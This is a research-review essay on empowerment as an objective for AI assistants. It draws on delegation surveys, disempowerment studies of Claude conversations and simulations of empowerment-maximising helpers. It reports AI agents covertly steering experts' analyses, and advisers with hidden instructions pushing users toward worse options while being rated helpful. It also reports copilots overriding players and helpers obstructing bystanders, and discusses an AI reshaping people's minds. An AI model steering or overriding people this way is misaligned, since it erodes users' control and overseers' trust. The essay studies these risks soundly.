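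An earlier study of parents in both countries, Orfali and Gordon's *Autonomy Gone Awry*, found that French parents were more satisfied with their babies' care than American parents and coped better with losing a child. The comparison can't show that leaving the decision to doctors caused this, because French doctors also seem to have built closer relationships with parents, and American parents often felt isolated. A hospital could build equally close relationships with parents and still let them decide.

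Botti and colleagues therefore added three laboratory studies in which people imagined such a decision. They felt worse when they saw themselves as the cause of the outcome than when somebody else had made the same choice. Control had the opposite effect in the experiments on dogs, where it let them end something bad. A parent in this position can only choose which bad thing happens, and may feel guilty about either.

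People in the laboratory studies only imagined making a decision about a dying child, so the results are weak evidence about how long such guilt lasts. The parents who were interviewed had really faced the decision, but there were few of them and their circumstances differed. Still, both kinds of evidence support the same conclusion.

Participants disliked making the decision, but they also resented giving up the option to make it, so it doesn't follow that doctors should always decide. If the choice is between continuing and ending treatment, parents have one bit of empowerment when they decide and zero when doctors do, so an AI maximising empowerment would always leave the decision to the parents. A doctor who knows the family might instead make a clear recommendation and take responsibility for it, while listening for any sign that the parents disagree.

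### Spending options

People also give up options because they want the things those options can get them. A person who marries gives up the chance to marry somebody else, and a person who buys dinner can't spend the same money again. Several commenters thought Cannell had overlooked this in his essay, which proposed that empowerment is almost all an AI needs to aim for. One of them, Stephen Zhao, gave the examples of tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and environmentalists who volunteer to be tied to a tree. He argued that at some point people want to commit to a decision and accept its consequences, even when that reduces their empowerment.

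The protester's case is especially difficult for an assistant that aims to empower people, because the protest works only if the protester can't easily leave. If they could, the loggers could threaten them until they left. An assistant that quietly loosened the ropes to give the protester more options would therefore undermine the protest.

Cannell replied that many apparent losses of empowerment are exchanges of one kind for another. Money spent on an evening with friends buys social influence, and a submarine trip provides knowledge and a good story. He accepted that some spending is purely for pleasure, such as an expensive meal eaten alone at home. For these cases he relied on his proposal that the AI use empowerment as its long-term goal and learn people's short-term wants directly. He thought the short-term wants would be much easier to learn.

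His first reply is right about some cases. Marriage can give two people a home and security that neither could have alone. A promise to stay can also make it safe for a partner to move to another city, which opens up possibilities for both. But people may marry for other reasons, and these benefits may not outweigh the options that marriage closes off. If every sacrifice counts as a hidden gain in some other kind of power, the claim that people seek empowerment can't be wrong, and an AI can't use it to decide which sacrifices to support. We could test the submarine example by asking tourists whether they would still go if they could never tell anyone about it, since those who would aren't going for the story.

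Cannell's division between short and long term works better for choosing meals than for deciding whether to marry. People eat thousands of meals and know within an hour whether they enjoyed one, so an AI has plenty of evidence to learn from. It has less evidence about marriage, because few people marry more than once or twice and they may need decades to find out whether it was a good idea. Under this division, an AI would use empowerment to judge long-term commitments such as marrying, having children or joining a monastery. People often make these commitments knowing that they will have fewer options, and empowerment does not measure what they hope to gain from the commitment itself.

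Even for a decision about dinner, the AI needs to know how much pleasure would justify losing one bit of empowerment. Suppose the number of things a person could do in ten years is proportional to their savings. For someone with $10,000, a $100 meal uses up 1% of their savings and reduces their empowerment by log₂(1/0.99) ≈ 0.014 bits. For someone with $200, the same meal reduces it by a full bit. It seems right that the poorer person should take the decision more seriously. But whether either should buy the meal also depends on how much they enjoy such meals and what else they want from life, which the AI would have to learn from them.

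Delaying the meal doesn't solve the problem. An AI that always looks at a person's options ten years ahead will prefer saving this year, and will prefer it again next year for the same reason. The person could reach old age with many options but having had few good dinners. Cannell suggested matching the weight the AI gives to later years to the person's own patience. Zhao objected that a short horizon makes the AI short-sighted, a long one makes it hoard, and one that adjusts to circumstances is hard to design. He also pointed to a simulated lunar lander in which an assistant that gave too much weight to empowerment kept its pilot hovering instead of landing. Cannell thought the game was too short to be a fair test, since a real pilot who never landed would run out of fuel.

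Another commenter asked what an empowering AI would do if someone no longer wanted to live after centuries of a full life. The AI would object, because the dead have no options. Cannell accepted this and argued that any well-designed AI would try to prevent suicide, since nearly everyone who is suicidal would rather be free of their suffering and live. This answer is good when the suffering is treatable, but less convincing for a dying patient whose pain nobody can relieve. One commenter noted that several countries permit euthanasia. Velleman worries about offering patients that option, but still thinks it is right to help some of them die. An AI could agree with him only if it valued something besides the patient's remaining options.

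Cannell's best reply is that an AI seeking to empower someone would also give them power over the AI, so they could overrule its advice. That would protect people from an assistant that tried to forbid a marriage or an expensive meal. It would protect them less from an assistant that forbade nothing but always mentioned the drawbacks of committing, found one more flat to look at, or suggested waiting another year. People who followed its advice would keep their options open longer than they had meant to, and some would expire while they waited.

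## Do people keep control when AI offers to decide?

Being able to overrule an AI protects people only if they sometimes do it. The laboratory experiments on decision rights suggest they would, since participants gave up money to keep a choice. But the experimenters asked them outright whether they wanted to keep it, and an assistant's users rarely face that question. They get a draft, a plan or a suggestion, and they can lose control by accepting it without much thought.

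### What people say they would hand over

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults about 45 tasks in nine areas of life. Each person considered one task from each area and said how much of it they would want an AI to do if the AI could do the whole task, from "none" (0) to "the entire amount" (4). About 15% of the answers were "the entire amount", 16% were "none", and the rest fell in between.

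People were most willing to delegate travel (average 2.40) and communication (2.37). They were least willing to delegate mental health and emotional support (1.51), where 32% of answers were "none". People were split on personal finance, delegating everything in 17% of answers and nothing in 19%.

Trust in the AI mattered most. After adjusting for other differences, people who trusted the AI one point more on a five-point scale rated their wish to delegate the task 0.47 points higher. People who worried one point more that their lives would become less exciting or fulfilling rated it only 0.08 points lower. If these answers are a good guide, many people keep tasks mainly because they doubt the AI will do them well, and they will hand over more as it improves. But people rated their trust and their wish to delegate in the same questionnaire, and someone who wants to get rid of a chore may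 convince themselves that the AI can be trusted with it.

Participants who wanted some help also described how the AI should provide it. In about 48% of their answers, they wanted it to carry out the task, in 66% they wanted it to assist or work alongside them, and in 26% they wanted both. One person wanted an AI to find a time for an appointment but ask before confirming it. Wheeler and colleagues call this bounded autonomy and think people often prefer it. However, only 8.8% of the answers explicitly included a right to review, approve or override what the AI did. Some people may have taken that right for granted.

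The survey described hypothetical tasks. About 88% of its participants called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about AI, and 62% had a positive attitude towards it.

Other surveys also find that people want to stay involved. In 2025, Yijia Shao and colleagues audited 844 tasks in 104 American occupations. Wheeler and colleagues report that workers in the audit most often preferred an equal partnership with AI, and that for nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human involvement than experts considered technically necessary. In a Pew Research Center survey the same year, half of American adults said they were more worried than excited about AI in daily life, and most wanted more say in how it is used in their own lives. They might want that say to protect their privacy or to be able to switch AI off, so the survey doesn't show that people want to make more decisions themselves.

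### An agent with a secret preference

Experts who give work to an AI agent usually assume that they still make the important decisions, as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out in *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial that Anthropic published in October 2026.

In one study, 50 analysts evaluated an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative. All had experience in causal inference, which means estimating cause and effect from data. Each used Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code, and then recommended either extending the service to every farm or ending it.

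*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four decisions the analysts had to make, each with two defensible answers. For example, they could measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating costs, and they could count every farm equally or give more weight to farms that produced more.

For each decision, a coin flip secretly determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had to argue for that option honestly, without distorting the data, and change its mind if the data clearly went against it. Analysts agreed with the agent 86% of the time. Because the coin was fair, they would have agreed with it about half the time if they had ignored it.

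If the two options were equally popular overall, the coin flip carried about 0.42 bits of information about each choice. But neither empowerment nor effective empowerment tracks what determines a person's actions. The analysts' empowerment was a full bit for each decision whatever the agent argued, because they could still have picked either option. Effective empowerment wouldn't show the agent's influence either, because the option the analyst picked was always the one used in the report.

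In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a side, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial. Many analysts probably had no view yet for it to change. But when an analyst did have a view and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched sides 60% of the time.

A coin flip also determined whether the agent favoured extending or ending the service. The agent's position moved the analysts' recommendations by 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). With 50 people, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 35 points. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. So an agent may be able to lead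 people to a conclusion without arguing for it, by influencing the earlier steps.

Afterwards, the analysts correctly recalled most of what they had decided, and over half felt the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. None suspected that someone had assigned the agent's preferences.

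The trial probably exaggerates the influence of an ordinary agent, which isn't told to take a side. The analysts were also new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. But ordinary agents also favor some options. When the researchers ran the agent without telling it which options to favor, it picked the same five in 91% of runs.

### Losses people can see

People seem much less relaxed when an agent acts without asking. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read files and send messages. In the task where the agent wrote to a professor on the student's behalf, the students' trust in it fell to 3.10 out of 5, and their wish for it to ask first rose to 4.65.

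In another task, the agent checked which version of an assignment to submit. A mistake there would have been more serious, but the students could verify the answer, and their trust didn't fall in the same way. Pochampally and colleagues think people object most to actions that are irreversible and visible to others. Students also regretted actions the agent took without first showing them what it would do, even when they rated the result a success. The researchers call this delegation regret.

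This small study covered students at one university, who worked with invented documents and a test email account. Even so, the students disliked losing control of a single email, while the analysts in the trial seem not to have minded an agent that influenced most of their analysis. That agent left each final choice to the analysts, so they had no obvious moment to object.

### When people ask the machine to decide

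Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Unlike researchers who measure empowerment in bits, they call a conversation disempowering if it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, their value judgments less their own, or their actions less consistent with their values. Deferring to somebody or losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars, doesn't count by itself.

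For example, a person deciding whether to support a building project might come to believe that the site is scrubland when it is a forest with endangered species. They might know about the forest but let the AI persuade them that it matters less than they really think. Or they might know the facts and their own views, but send an AI-written public comment that doesn't express their position.

A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for these harms. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations where the harms hardly arise, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of harm in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. Anthropic's summary of the study gives the approximate rates.

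| Potential harm | What counts as severe | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or invents facts | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | The user systematically hands moral judgments to the AI | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

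These rates are rough. The researchers found that over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of the human ratings. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every conversation mild would fail only when the human rating was severe.

The overall rates are also low partly because so many conversations are about technical work. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the harms, compared with fewer than 1% of those about software. Such potential was also more common when users were vulnerable, emotionally attached to the AI or dependent on it.

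Users mostly gave up control on their own initiative. They asked whether they were in the wrong, what they should do and what to write, and they seldom disputed the answers. In some conversations, users asked for one romantic message after another and apparently sent them with little or no editing. An AI that maximised empowerment would have no reason to refuse, because a ready-made message adds an option and users can still write their own.

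The researchers also looked for signs that a user had acted on a distortion, such as confronting an imagined conspirator or regretting a message the AI had written. They found signs that users had acted on false beliefs in about 1 conversation in 2,100, and that they had taken actions they regretted or that were similarly distorted in about 1 in 5,600. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret a message don't always come back to tell the AI.

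### Good ratings, then bad ones

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when there were signs that someone had acted on a distorted value judgment or taken a distorted action.

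A likely explanation is that users immediately get what they asked for, whether that is agreement, a verdict on their partner or a finished message. The problems come later, when the message starts an argument or they realize it doesn't sound like them.

The exception was users who seemed to have acted on false beliefs, who still rated the conversations better than average. People usually learn from the reply that they sent a bad message, but someone who thinks their colleagues are spying on them may take every awkward silence as confirmation.

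The fall in ratings is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers often identified an action as distorted because the user expressed regret, and people who express regret are less likely to give a thumbs up. They would probably have missed someone who sent a message that didn't reflect their values but was pleased with the result. The ratings also come from different conversations, so they don't show the same people changing their minds.

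### Four explanations for deferring

People may defer to AI on matters they don't care about. The analysts had no stake in a fictional cooperative and may not have minded how anyone measured its crops. But a general indifference to control is hard to reconcile with the students' regret about the email, or with the money that people gave up in the laboratory to keep a decision.

They may instead care about feeling in control. The analysts made each choice themselves and signed the report, which may have been enough for them. This would fit the experiments in which an unused button helped people cope with noise. But their sense that the recommendation was theirs doesn't show that they wanted only that feeling, since people who want real control also like to feel that they have it.

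Deferring may also be a sensible way to save effort. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese report on the trial, 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with the agent. Someone who gets so much better work in less time has good reason to trust the agent in general. But being good at code doesn't make it a good judge of whether to count every farm equally, and its preference on that question was random in the trial.

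IT之家 reports that neither experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence on analysts, although more expert analysts should defer less if they are delegating sensibly. A sample of 50 people is too small to rule out a moderate difference. Expertise did seem to matter in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), in which 20 professionals worked on the same data-science hiring test with the same agent. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked what the agent had done, even though this meant finishing less.

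The fourth possibility is that people don't notice the agent's influence. Analysts who always took the agent's side were as confident in their recommendation as the other analysts, and few mentioned the agent when they explained themselves. Their not mentioning it is weak evidence, because people who justify a method normally give the reasons for it rather than say where they heard them.

An equally good argument for the other option would apparently have persuaded most of the same people. That is a problem, even though people can reasonably be persuaded by a good argument and regard the conclusion as their own. KIberblick notes that the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose differently, and that in 39% of decisions the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

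Researchers could separate these explanations by adding two steps to the trial. First, they would ask analysts whether they would have chosen differently if the agent had favoured the other option. The trial already shows how often they would have. Second, they would offer to show analysts how the agent had steered them and the best case for the other option, and to let them revise the report. To test whether the stakes matter, the researchers would promise some analysts a large bonus if independent experts rated their report highly.

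| Explanation | Would a different agent have changed your choice? | Response to the offer |
|---|---|---|
| They don't value control | Often yes | Ignore it unless revising would earn a bonus |
| They value the feeling of control | Usually no | Prefer not to know |
| They delegate sensibly | Often yes | Revise the choices that matter and leave the rest |
| They don't notice the influence | Usually no | Accept it and be surprised |

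When people let AI decide, the existing evidence fits a mixture of wanting to save effort and not noticing the loss of control better than it fits indifference to control. People reasonably let a capable agent do the work, but don't realise how many judgments it is also making for them. They object when they can see an agent overstepping. But nobody has run a test that separates these explanations, and the mixture probably differs between an analyst with a deadline and a lonely person asking whether their partner loves them.

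### Why approval is a poor guide

A company might check whether its assistant leaves people in control by asking users or looking at which conversations they rate highly. Ratings can reflect a loss of control only if users know about the loss and mind it when they rate the conversation.

Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues tested what happens when users don't know that an AI adviser has been told to steer them. Their September 2026 experiment, described in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), had 233 participants. Participants rated four ways of handling a financial or emotional problem, such as choosing a fitness tracker or resolving a fight with a friend. They then talked to an AI adviser and rated the options again. Some advisers were neutral, while others had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option.

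The biased advisers multiplied the odds that people would prefer a worse option by roughly five to eight, a shift of up to 38 percentage points for the financial problems and up to 20 for the emotional ones. Yet 76% to 87% of participants called them helpful, depending on the adviser and the kind of problem. For the neutral adviser, the figure was 97.5% on the financial problems but only 87% on the emotional ones, where one of the biased advisers did almost as well. The problems were hypothetical, and some participants suspected an ulterior motive. Even so, a company relying on these ratings could easily have kept an adviser that steered users toward worse options.

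An assistant can also serve people badly without any hidden aim. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, volunteers told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and AI agents then bargained for them. Some agents ran on Opus, a strong model, and others on the weaker Haiku. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that people with the weaker agents got worse prices but rated their deals as just as fair (4.06, compared with 4.05 for people with the stronger agents). They couldn't see the deal that a better agent would have made. Of 28 people who had used both, 17 preferred the run with the stronger agent and 11 the run with the weaker one, a split that could easily have arisen by chance.

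This also matters for training, because companies often train assistants using a preference model, which is built from human ratings and scores possible answers. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model on 360 prompts written to draw disempowering answers from an assistant. They had Claude write up to 32 answers to each prompt and kept the one the preference model scored highest. The share of disempowering answers didn't change much when there were more answers to choose from. So training on approval doesn't have to make the problem worse, but it didn't solve it here.

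Approval ratings are more useful for catching losses that people notice. If the students with OpenClaw had been rating an agent in training, it would have learnt to ask before sending an email. The analysts' ratings would probably not have taught their agent to present the case for the other option, because few of them noticed it was missing. Any study that asks people which assistant they prefer has the same problem, including the user study of a coding assistant trained to empower programmers.

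## What machines do when told to maximise a person's options

Researchers have built several assistants that try to increase a partner's options or control without inferring the partner's goal. The early ones worked in small simulated worlds, where researchers can easily see what an assistant did and often work out why. Later ones helped people play a game or write code. These tests are more realistic, but their results are harder to interpret.

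### Opening doors and blocking tunnels

In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained helper programs to increase the number of places a partner program could reach. The partner had already learned to fetch an apple on a small grid. The helpers could track where the partner went but weren't given its goal.

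The simplest measure counted the squares the partner could reach within a set number of steps. Another used entropy, which gives less weight to squares the partner would rarely reach. If the result of every action is certain, this equals effective empowerment, the information carried by the partner's actual actions. But if chance plays a part, a partner blown around at random by the wind could score highly without controlling where it went.

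In the first test, the apple was behind a door that stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. Only helpers that looked far enough ahead stood on the switch, and their partners got the apple.

In the second test, the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of a narrow tunnel. The partner could get it unaided, so the helper only had to keep out of the way. Some short-sighted helpers blocked the entrance. A partner in a tunnel has fewer next moves than one in an open room, so a helper that considers only the next few moves treats entering the tunnel as a loss. Over 12 steps, which is enough to get anywhere on this grid, the partner can go in and come out again, so blocking the tunnel only reduces the number of squares the partner can reach. Helpers that looked 12 steps ahead and gave enough weight to the future stayed clear of the tunnel.

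A longer horizon helps only if the measure is sound. Franzmeyer and colleagues also ran the method from *AvE*, the 2020 study by Du and colleagues, on the same grids with 12 different horizons. The helper opened the door with horizons of two to five steps but left the tunnel clear only with horizons of one or two, so only the two-step horizon worked in both tests. The researchers suspect that the method's estimate mixed the helper's own options with the partner's.

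For harder games, Franzmeyer and colleagues used a measure that took less computation, the unpredictability of the partner's next move. In a foraging game where two players had to stand beside an apple to collect it, the helper did about as well as one trained directly on the partner's score. In a game of tag, three helpers protected a partner from its pursuers better than helpers trained on whether the partner was caught. The researchers think this is because the number of options gives feedback at every moment, whereas the partner is caught only occasionally.

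The measure that takes less compute works in tag because a player with only one escape route is easy to catch. Elsewhere it rewards indecision. Someone who is equally likely to make any of four moves scores 2 bits, while someone who makes one move 97% of the time and each of the others 1% scores about 0.24 bits. The second person may know what they want, and a helper could raise their score by removing the option they prefer.

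### A copilot that won't land

Du and colleagues had already tested their method with people. Twenty participants tried to land a simulated spacecraft between two flags, using a main thruster and two side thrusters. A copilot replaced a player's command if another seemed sufficiently better. The copilot was given the player's last 20 commands but not the positions of the flags.

Every player flew with two copilots. During training, both earned a reward when the craft landed in the right place, and one also earned a bonus meant to represent the player's empowerment. Computing empowerment directly would have been too slow, so the researchers simulated ten random flights from each moment of the game and measured how widely the end points were spread.

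Players landed successfully 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the one that earned the bonus. The second copilot kept the craft slower and steadier, though players lost some sideways control. They agreed more strongly that it made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale). They also gave higher ratings for having enough control (4.7 against 3.6), but this difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions. The evidence that players succeeded more often is therefore stronger than the evidence that they felt more in control.

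The experiment also tests empowerment as an addition to a goal, because both copilots had learned to land. In simulations, the best weight for the empowerment bonus was only 0.001. When the researchers set the weight too high, the copilot tended to override the player and hover.

Two problems could explain the hovering. First, the spread of end points depends on what the craft can do, whoever is flying it, so a copilot can increase the spread by taking control away from the player. A better estimate of the player's options would fix that. Second, a craft in steady flight can go in many directions, while one that has landed can't, so even a perfect measure of the player's options could favour staying in the air. Cannell replies that a real craft would run out of fuel, but that gives the copilot a reason only to land eventually, not to land when or where the player wants.

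### Learning control from what people do

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues looked for an estimate that would work in more complicated settings. They used effective empowerment instead of the original maximum, because an assistant can estimate it from records of what people did and what happened next.

Their system learns two predictions of later states. One takes account of the person's latest action and the other doesn't. The assistant's reward depends on the difference between them:

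$$\log_2 \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a)}{P(s^+ \mid s)}$$

Here *s* is the current state, *a* is the person's action and *s*⁺ is a later state. Suppose someone reaches the kitchen 80% of the time after turning left, but only 40% of the time overall. If they turn left and reach the kitchen, the formula gives log₂(0.8/0.4) = 1 bit. Averaging over all actions and later states gives the mutual information. The assistant also plans ahead to bring the person into states where their later actions will affect what happens. A greedy version that considered only its immediate reward did far worse.

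Myers and colleagues first tested their method on the grid of heavy blocks from the 2020 study. With two blocks, their method and the older one did about equally well. With more blocks, the older method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. They then tested their method in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A program trained to imitate human play took the role of the human cook. The table gives the average scores in three kitchens.

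| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method beat the random helper by 21% to 40%. In the cramped room, the older method scored 5.1 while random movement scored 69.3, so the older method must have been getting in the way.

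In one kitchen, the helper waited until the cook put an onion in an empty pot and then added another onion to that pot, although a second pot was nearly full. This would suit a cook who had a reason for starting a new pot. A cook who had overlooked the nearly full pot would probably prefer a helper that finished filling it, but the study did not test this with people.

Effective empowerment also lacks one advantage of the original measure, which gives an assistant a reason to unlock a door even for someone who has stopped trying it. If the person never tries the door, unlocking it doesn't change the information in their actions, so an assistant that maximised effective empowerment would have no reason to unlock it. Like an assistant that infers goals, it could leave people with the limits they have got used to.

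### A coding assistant that stops early

In October 2025, Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to a language model that suggests code while someone types. Their assistant completes text it can easily predict and leaves the rest to the programmer.

To train the assistant, the researchers cut existing programs off at random points and used a language model to estimate the probability of the code that came next, for each possible length. They kept the longest stretch whose probability stayed above a threshold, and trained the assistant to write that much and stop. The probability falls with every added token, or word fragment. If each token is 90% likely, a threshold of 80% allows two tokens, because 0.9² = 0.81, and a threshold of about 6% allows 26. The researchers used the 80% threshold in simulations and the 6% threshold with people.

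The link to empowerment is an inequality. The information that the programmer's next piece of text carries about the future can't be greater than the uncertainty about that text:

$$I(A;S) \leq H(A)$$

If the next piece of code is easy to guess, the programmer exerts little control by typing it and loses little if the assistant types it instead. But code that is hard to guess doesn't always give the programmer much control. An unusual variable name, for example, makes no difference to what the program does.

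The estimate can also go wrong because it is based on the language model's own expectations. In the trial with the fictional farming cooperative, an agent without instructions about which methods to favour nearly always made the same choices. A model with such consistent preferences might treat a choice as predictable and keep writing, making a decision that the programmer had not yet settled.

Ellis and colleagues first tested the assistant with simulated programmers on 554 contest problems. When a large Llama model acted as the programmer, it solved 28.2% of the problems with the assistant, compared with 17.0% with the best alternative. The programmer accepted a larger share of suggestions from an assistant limited to ten tokens (54% against 32%) but solved only 15.6% of the problems with it, so a high acceptance rate doesn't show that an assistant is helping.

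Eighteen people then took part in a study, each working on a short Python problem for 25 minutes alone, followed by 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. One was the empowerment assistant and the other was an ordinary model limited to 20 tokens. Fourteen participants, or 78%, said they would enjoy the empowerment assistant more in practice. With so few people, the true share could plausibly be from 52% to 94%. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, a result that could easily be due to chance.

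The empowerment assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, 38% fewer than the other assistant's 333. Participants accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, a rate 31% higher than the other assistant's 6.18%. That works out to about 17 accepted suggestions per person from the empowerment assistant and 21 from the other. Participants also deleted less of what they had accepted from the empowerment assistant, 9.6 characters per suggestion compared with 12.9.

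People may therefore have liked the assistant because it interrupted them less. Its suggestions were also about half as long. In the simulations, stopping at the right place seemed to matter, because the assistant did much better than one trained to stop after a random number of tokens, but the study with people didn't include that comparison. The formula doesn't determine where the assistant should stop, and the threshold used with people came partly from people's preferences, since the researchers picked both assistants after a pilot in which participants tended to prefer them.

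The study is weak evidence about wellbeing. After half an hour with the assistants, participants compared them on relevance, deletions and expected enjoyment. They weren't asked whether they felt in control, and the published results don't show whether they solved the problem more often or understood their code better. Sharma and colleagues warn that training an AI for short-term satisfaction may undermine people's empowerment in the long term. A preference after 15 minutes can't show whether this assistant avoids that danger, but a trial over several months could if it also measured how well programmers worked without help and how satisfied they were with their jobs.

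The study shows that an assistant can be more welcome when it does less, which fits the evidence that people mind when an agent visibly oversteps. But the assistant never calculated how much control a programmer had, and it had no reason to add options. The study therefore tested leaving decisions to people, and it provides little evidence about what happens when a machine tries to give them as many options as it can.

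### When helping one person hurts another

Increasing one person's options can also reduce other people's. An assistant could keep a manager's calendar flexible by repeatedly reserving scarce meeting rooms, which would leave everyone else with fewer times to meet. Yang and colleagues give this example in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, first posted in November 2025, and study the problem in simulations.

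A user, a bystander and an assistant shared a grid of 25 squares with walls and boxes. The user and the bystander each walked towards a goal and got a new one when they arrived. The assistant learned either to increase the user's effective empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with that. The researchers counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander had less control than with an assistant that acted at random. Each figure in the table covers 100 randomly generated layouts.

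| What the assistant could do | Bystander disempowered when the assistant increased the user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered when it inferred the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant that maximised empowerment harmed bystanders less often than the one that inferred goals, and the difference was clear when the assistant could move any box. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove it. The empowerment assistant already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less to gain from freezing them.

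The assistants still harmed the bystander in several ways. One assistant, which couldn't pull boxes, pushed some towards the bystander's goal and then stayed on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another arranged boxes into a narrow gap and stood in it. In a third layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because doing so wouldn't have helped the user.

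The third case counts as harm if the assistant is compared with one acting at random, which would sometimes have moved the box by luck. It doesn't if the comparison is with having no assistant, because the bystander would have stayed trapped anyway. The definition also counts any loss of control, however small, so the percentages don't show how much control bystanders lost. And three agents on 25 squares will get in each other's way more than people in most offices do. The simulations show that the problem can arise without anyone intending it, but not how common it would be outside them.

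Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on 106 other layouts where an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. The new assistant gave the bystander more control in 52% of these and made no clear difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Someone would have to decide how much each person's control should count, and with many bystanders the assistant would need to know what all of them could do.

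### Which failures come from the goal itself

The table separates the failures that better engineering would fix from those that would remain even if an assistant could measure a person's options perfectly and far into the future.

| Failure | Main cause | Would a perfect, long-range measure fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Helper blocks a tunnel | Short horizon | Yes |
| Older method gets in the way in harder grids and kitchens | Poor estimate | Probably |
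| Copilot takes over the controls | Estimate ignores who is flying | Yes |
| Copilot avoids landing | Landing uses up options | Only if waiting costs options too |
| Assistant takes space from a bystander | Only the user's control counts | No |

Cannell is right to read the blocked tunnel as a failure of short planning. But these experiments hardly test his larger argument that the best plans for nearly all goals converge over a long horizon. Franzmeyer and colleagues looked 12 steps ahead on their small grid but only one step ahead in the harder games, because looking further took too much computation. Yang and colleagues looked three steps ahead and treated the last two as random. The coding assistant looks ahead only to the programmer's next piece of text. Apart from Myers and colleagues' work, most of the more realistic tests have used short horizons.

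The measure agreed best with what people or simulated users wanted when something was in their way, such as a closed door, a ring of boxes or a spacecraft they could barely fly. Researchers often chose such cases deliberately. Du and colleagues studied people trapped by blocks because that is when help matters most, and Yang and colleagues' layouts also start with the user hemmed in. The results resemble the evidence from animals, where control helped those in a bad situation. None of the experiments tested an assistant that kept adding options for people who already had plenty, as an assistant with this objective eventually would.

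The measure did worst when someone wanted to finish something, or when giving one person more options left another with fewer. Heitzig and Potham, who propose a redesigned measure, note that the original doesn't account for people's limited rationality, whether they attain their goals or how to combine the interests of several people. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who can travel to fewer places on holiday once they have a child, though nobody wants an assistant to stop them from having one.

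A capable assistant could also raise the score by changing the person. One commenter on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* couldn't see how the formula would distinguish helping someone by gathering resources for them from brainwashing them to be hungrier for power, so that they gathered more themselves. Cannell replied that an AI more capable than people would do better to produce the wealth itself. That makes brainwashing inefficient, but the formula still wouldn't count it as harm. Cannell also accepts in the essay that people's minds could eventually become the limit on their empowerment, and that the AI would then try to change those minds. He expects such changes to be in people's long-term interest.

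## How the objective could be changed to fit people better

Plain empowerment assumes people can use every option without making mistakes, and it covers only one person at a time. Heitzig and Potham's 2026 objective removes both limitations. Their AI estimates how likely a fallible person is to attain each of many possible goals, then combines the results for everyone it affects. It still doesn't estimate which goal anyone actually has.

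### Counting the goals a person can attain

A goal here is any condition that someone might want the world to meet, such as being in a certain room. For each goal, the AI predicts what the person would do if they had that goal and works out their chance of attaining it. This chance, *C*, counts for less the longer the person would have to wait. The person's power is then:

$$I = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

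The sum covers every possible goal *g*. The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, so a goal that the person attains half the time, for example, adds less than half as much as one they always attain.

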